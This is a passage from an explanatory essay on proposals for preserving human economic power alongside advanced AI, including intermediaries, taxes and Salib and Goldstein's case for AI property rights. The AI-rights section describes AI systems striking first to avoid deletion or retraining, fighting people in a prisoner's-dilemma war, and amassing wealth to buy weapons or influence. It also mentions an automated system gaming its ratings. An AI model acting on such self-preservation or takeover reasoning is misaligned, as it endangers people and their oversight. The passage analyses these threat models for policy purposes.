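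They want delegates to work from a record of what people value and why. In one method they describe, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks each person what they would pay attention to when advising her, for example whether she could talk to someone with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by following one of these values instead of another, and their judgments form a map of which values the group considers wisest.

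In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were both fair, even if their own value didn't win, which is impressive for such a divisive subject. But the participants were deciding what a chatbot should say. People who could lose their homes to a new data centre may be harder to satisfy. They would also need a way to overrule their delegate before construction began, which would give up some of the speed that made the delegate attractive.

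Edelman and colleagues propose *market intermediaries* to strengthen customers in a similar way. An intermediary would bargain for thousands of people at once and pay companies according to how much they benefit their users. Suppose 100,000 people use an AI assistant. The intermediary might pay the assistant's maker $5 a month for each user, plus up to $15 if the user later reports that it helped with what they had said mattered to them. The maker would earn $5 for a user the assistant only kept staring at a screen, but could earn $20 for one it helped to learn Spanish or see more of their friends.

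Courts would enforce these agreements like any other contract, but measuring the benefit is much harder. A company that earns $15 for a good report has a reason to influence the report, just as the delivery company's system learned to raise its ratings with small discounts. The intermediary also needs supervision, because the company might pay it for favorable assessments. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions and describe the research behind their approach as still mostly theoretical.

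Buying groups also can't replace lost income, so they would have little power over a company that earns most of its money from automated customers.

### Property rights for AI systems

The proposals so far try to keep property, or at least its benefits, in human hands. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. They want to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

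They are concerned with systems of roughly human ability that can plan ahead and whose goals differ from ours. Today a company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it. A system that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect that have a reason to shut it down sooner. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems don't attack |
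| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | Each side gets 1,000 | People get 5,000, AI systems get 0 |
| People don't attack | People get 0, AI systems get 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both sides attack and each get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 in peace. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

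A treaty between people and AI systems wouldn't prevent a war, because the winner could destroy the court meant to enforce it. Giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted would often fail too, because they would expect people to withdraw that right once it became a serious burden.

Small contracts are different because courts can enforce them and both sides gain. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it could have won by attacking.

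This calculation gives future trades the same value as trades today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but no number is enough if the discount is too large. If each trade is discounted by more than 0.06% relative to the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20% a year with one trade a day, but only about 3% with one trade a week, which is less than the 4% in Korinek and Lockwood's tax model. The payoffs are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that trade has to be large compared with what a winner could seize.

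The rights do not guarantee peace either, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and argue that granting the rights would also signal that people intend to cooperate.

They cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they involve people who had to go on living near one another. Trade also doesn't always prevent war, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

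### Whether AI wealth would outgrow human wealth

AI systems with property rights could save, invest and become richer than people, then buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but they argue that it depends on whether an AI system able to defeat people would gain more from doing so than from trading with them.

In one example, a war between people and AI systems would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI systems became strong enough to have a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. Both sides would still prefer peace, but the AI systems would accept it only if they got at least 72%. People could therefore avoid a war and still end up with as little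 as 8%.

Salib and Goldstein also think people could remain useful to AI systems that are better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce $1,000 of research or maintain ten servers in an hour. Maintaining one server then costs it $100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person anything less than $100 to do it. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. But if the system can rent enough computing power to run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it can maintain a server for 50 cents, so it won't pay a person more than that. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme stops protecting people if human work loses its value.

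The proposal includes limits to reduce the danger. Courts could refuse to recognise an AI system's property if the system used its wealth to become better at harming people. AI systems would have no right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. These limits make the proposal much safer than unrestricted ownership, but they require inspectors who can understand what the systems are doing and a state strong enough to act on what the inspectors find.

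These rights would therefore address the threat of war better than the gradual loss of wealth. A peaceful AI system that reinvests everything will still build wealth faster than people who have to spend some of theirs. A tax could slow this growth, but the rate would have to be low enough that owning property remained worthwhile. The rights would also be difficult to withdraw, because the AI systems would have good reason to fight if people tried to take the property back after a century.

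### Who would enforce the rules

Almost all of these measures need a working state. An owner registry needs courts, a tax needs collectors, and a law-following agent needs good laws. *How to Count AIs* suggests that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or limit an A-corp's size until it had earned a good record, but this would work only while officials still carried out voters' decisions. Measures adopted while governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers therefore have a better chance of lasting. But at that stage the danger is least visible and the measures' drawbacks are easiest to complain about.

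Firms can also leave. A firm worth $100 billion would owe $4 billion a year under a 4% tax, which gives it a strong reason to register in another country. *How to Count AIs* expresses hope that countries will recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, and predicts that large countries acting alone could push others to follow. Taxation offers a mixed precedent. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, but in 2025 the G7 governments backed an exemption for American ones from its main rules.

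A large country can still apply its rules to any firm that sells there, but this gives it less power over firms that sell mostly to other automated firms abroad. Even those firms need land, electricity and data centres. A government can tax the ones in its territory and cut off a firm's electricity if it refuses to pay.
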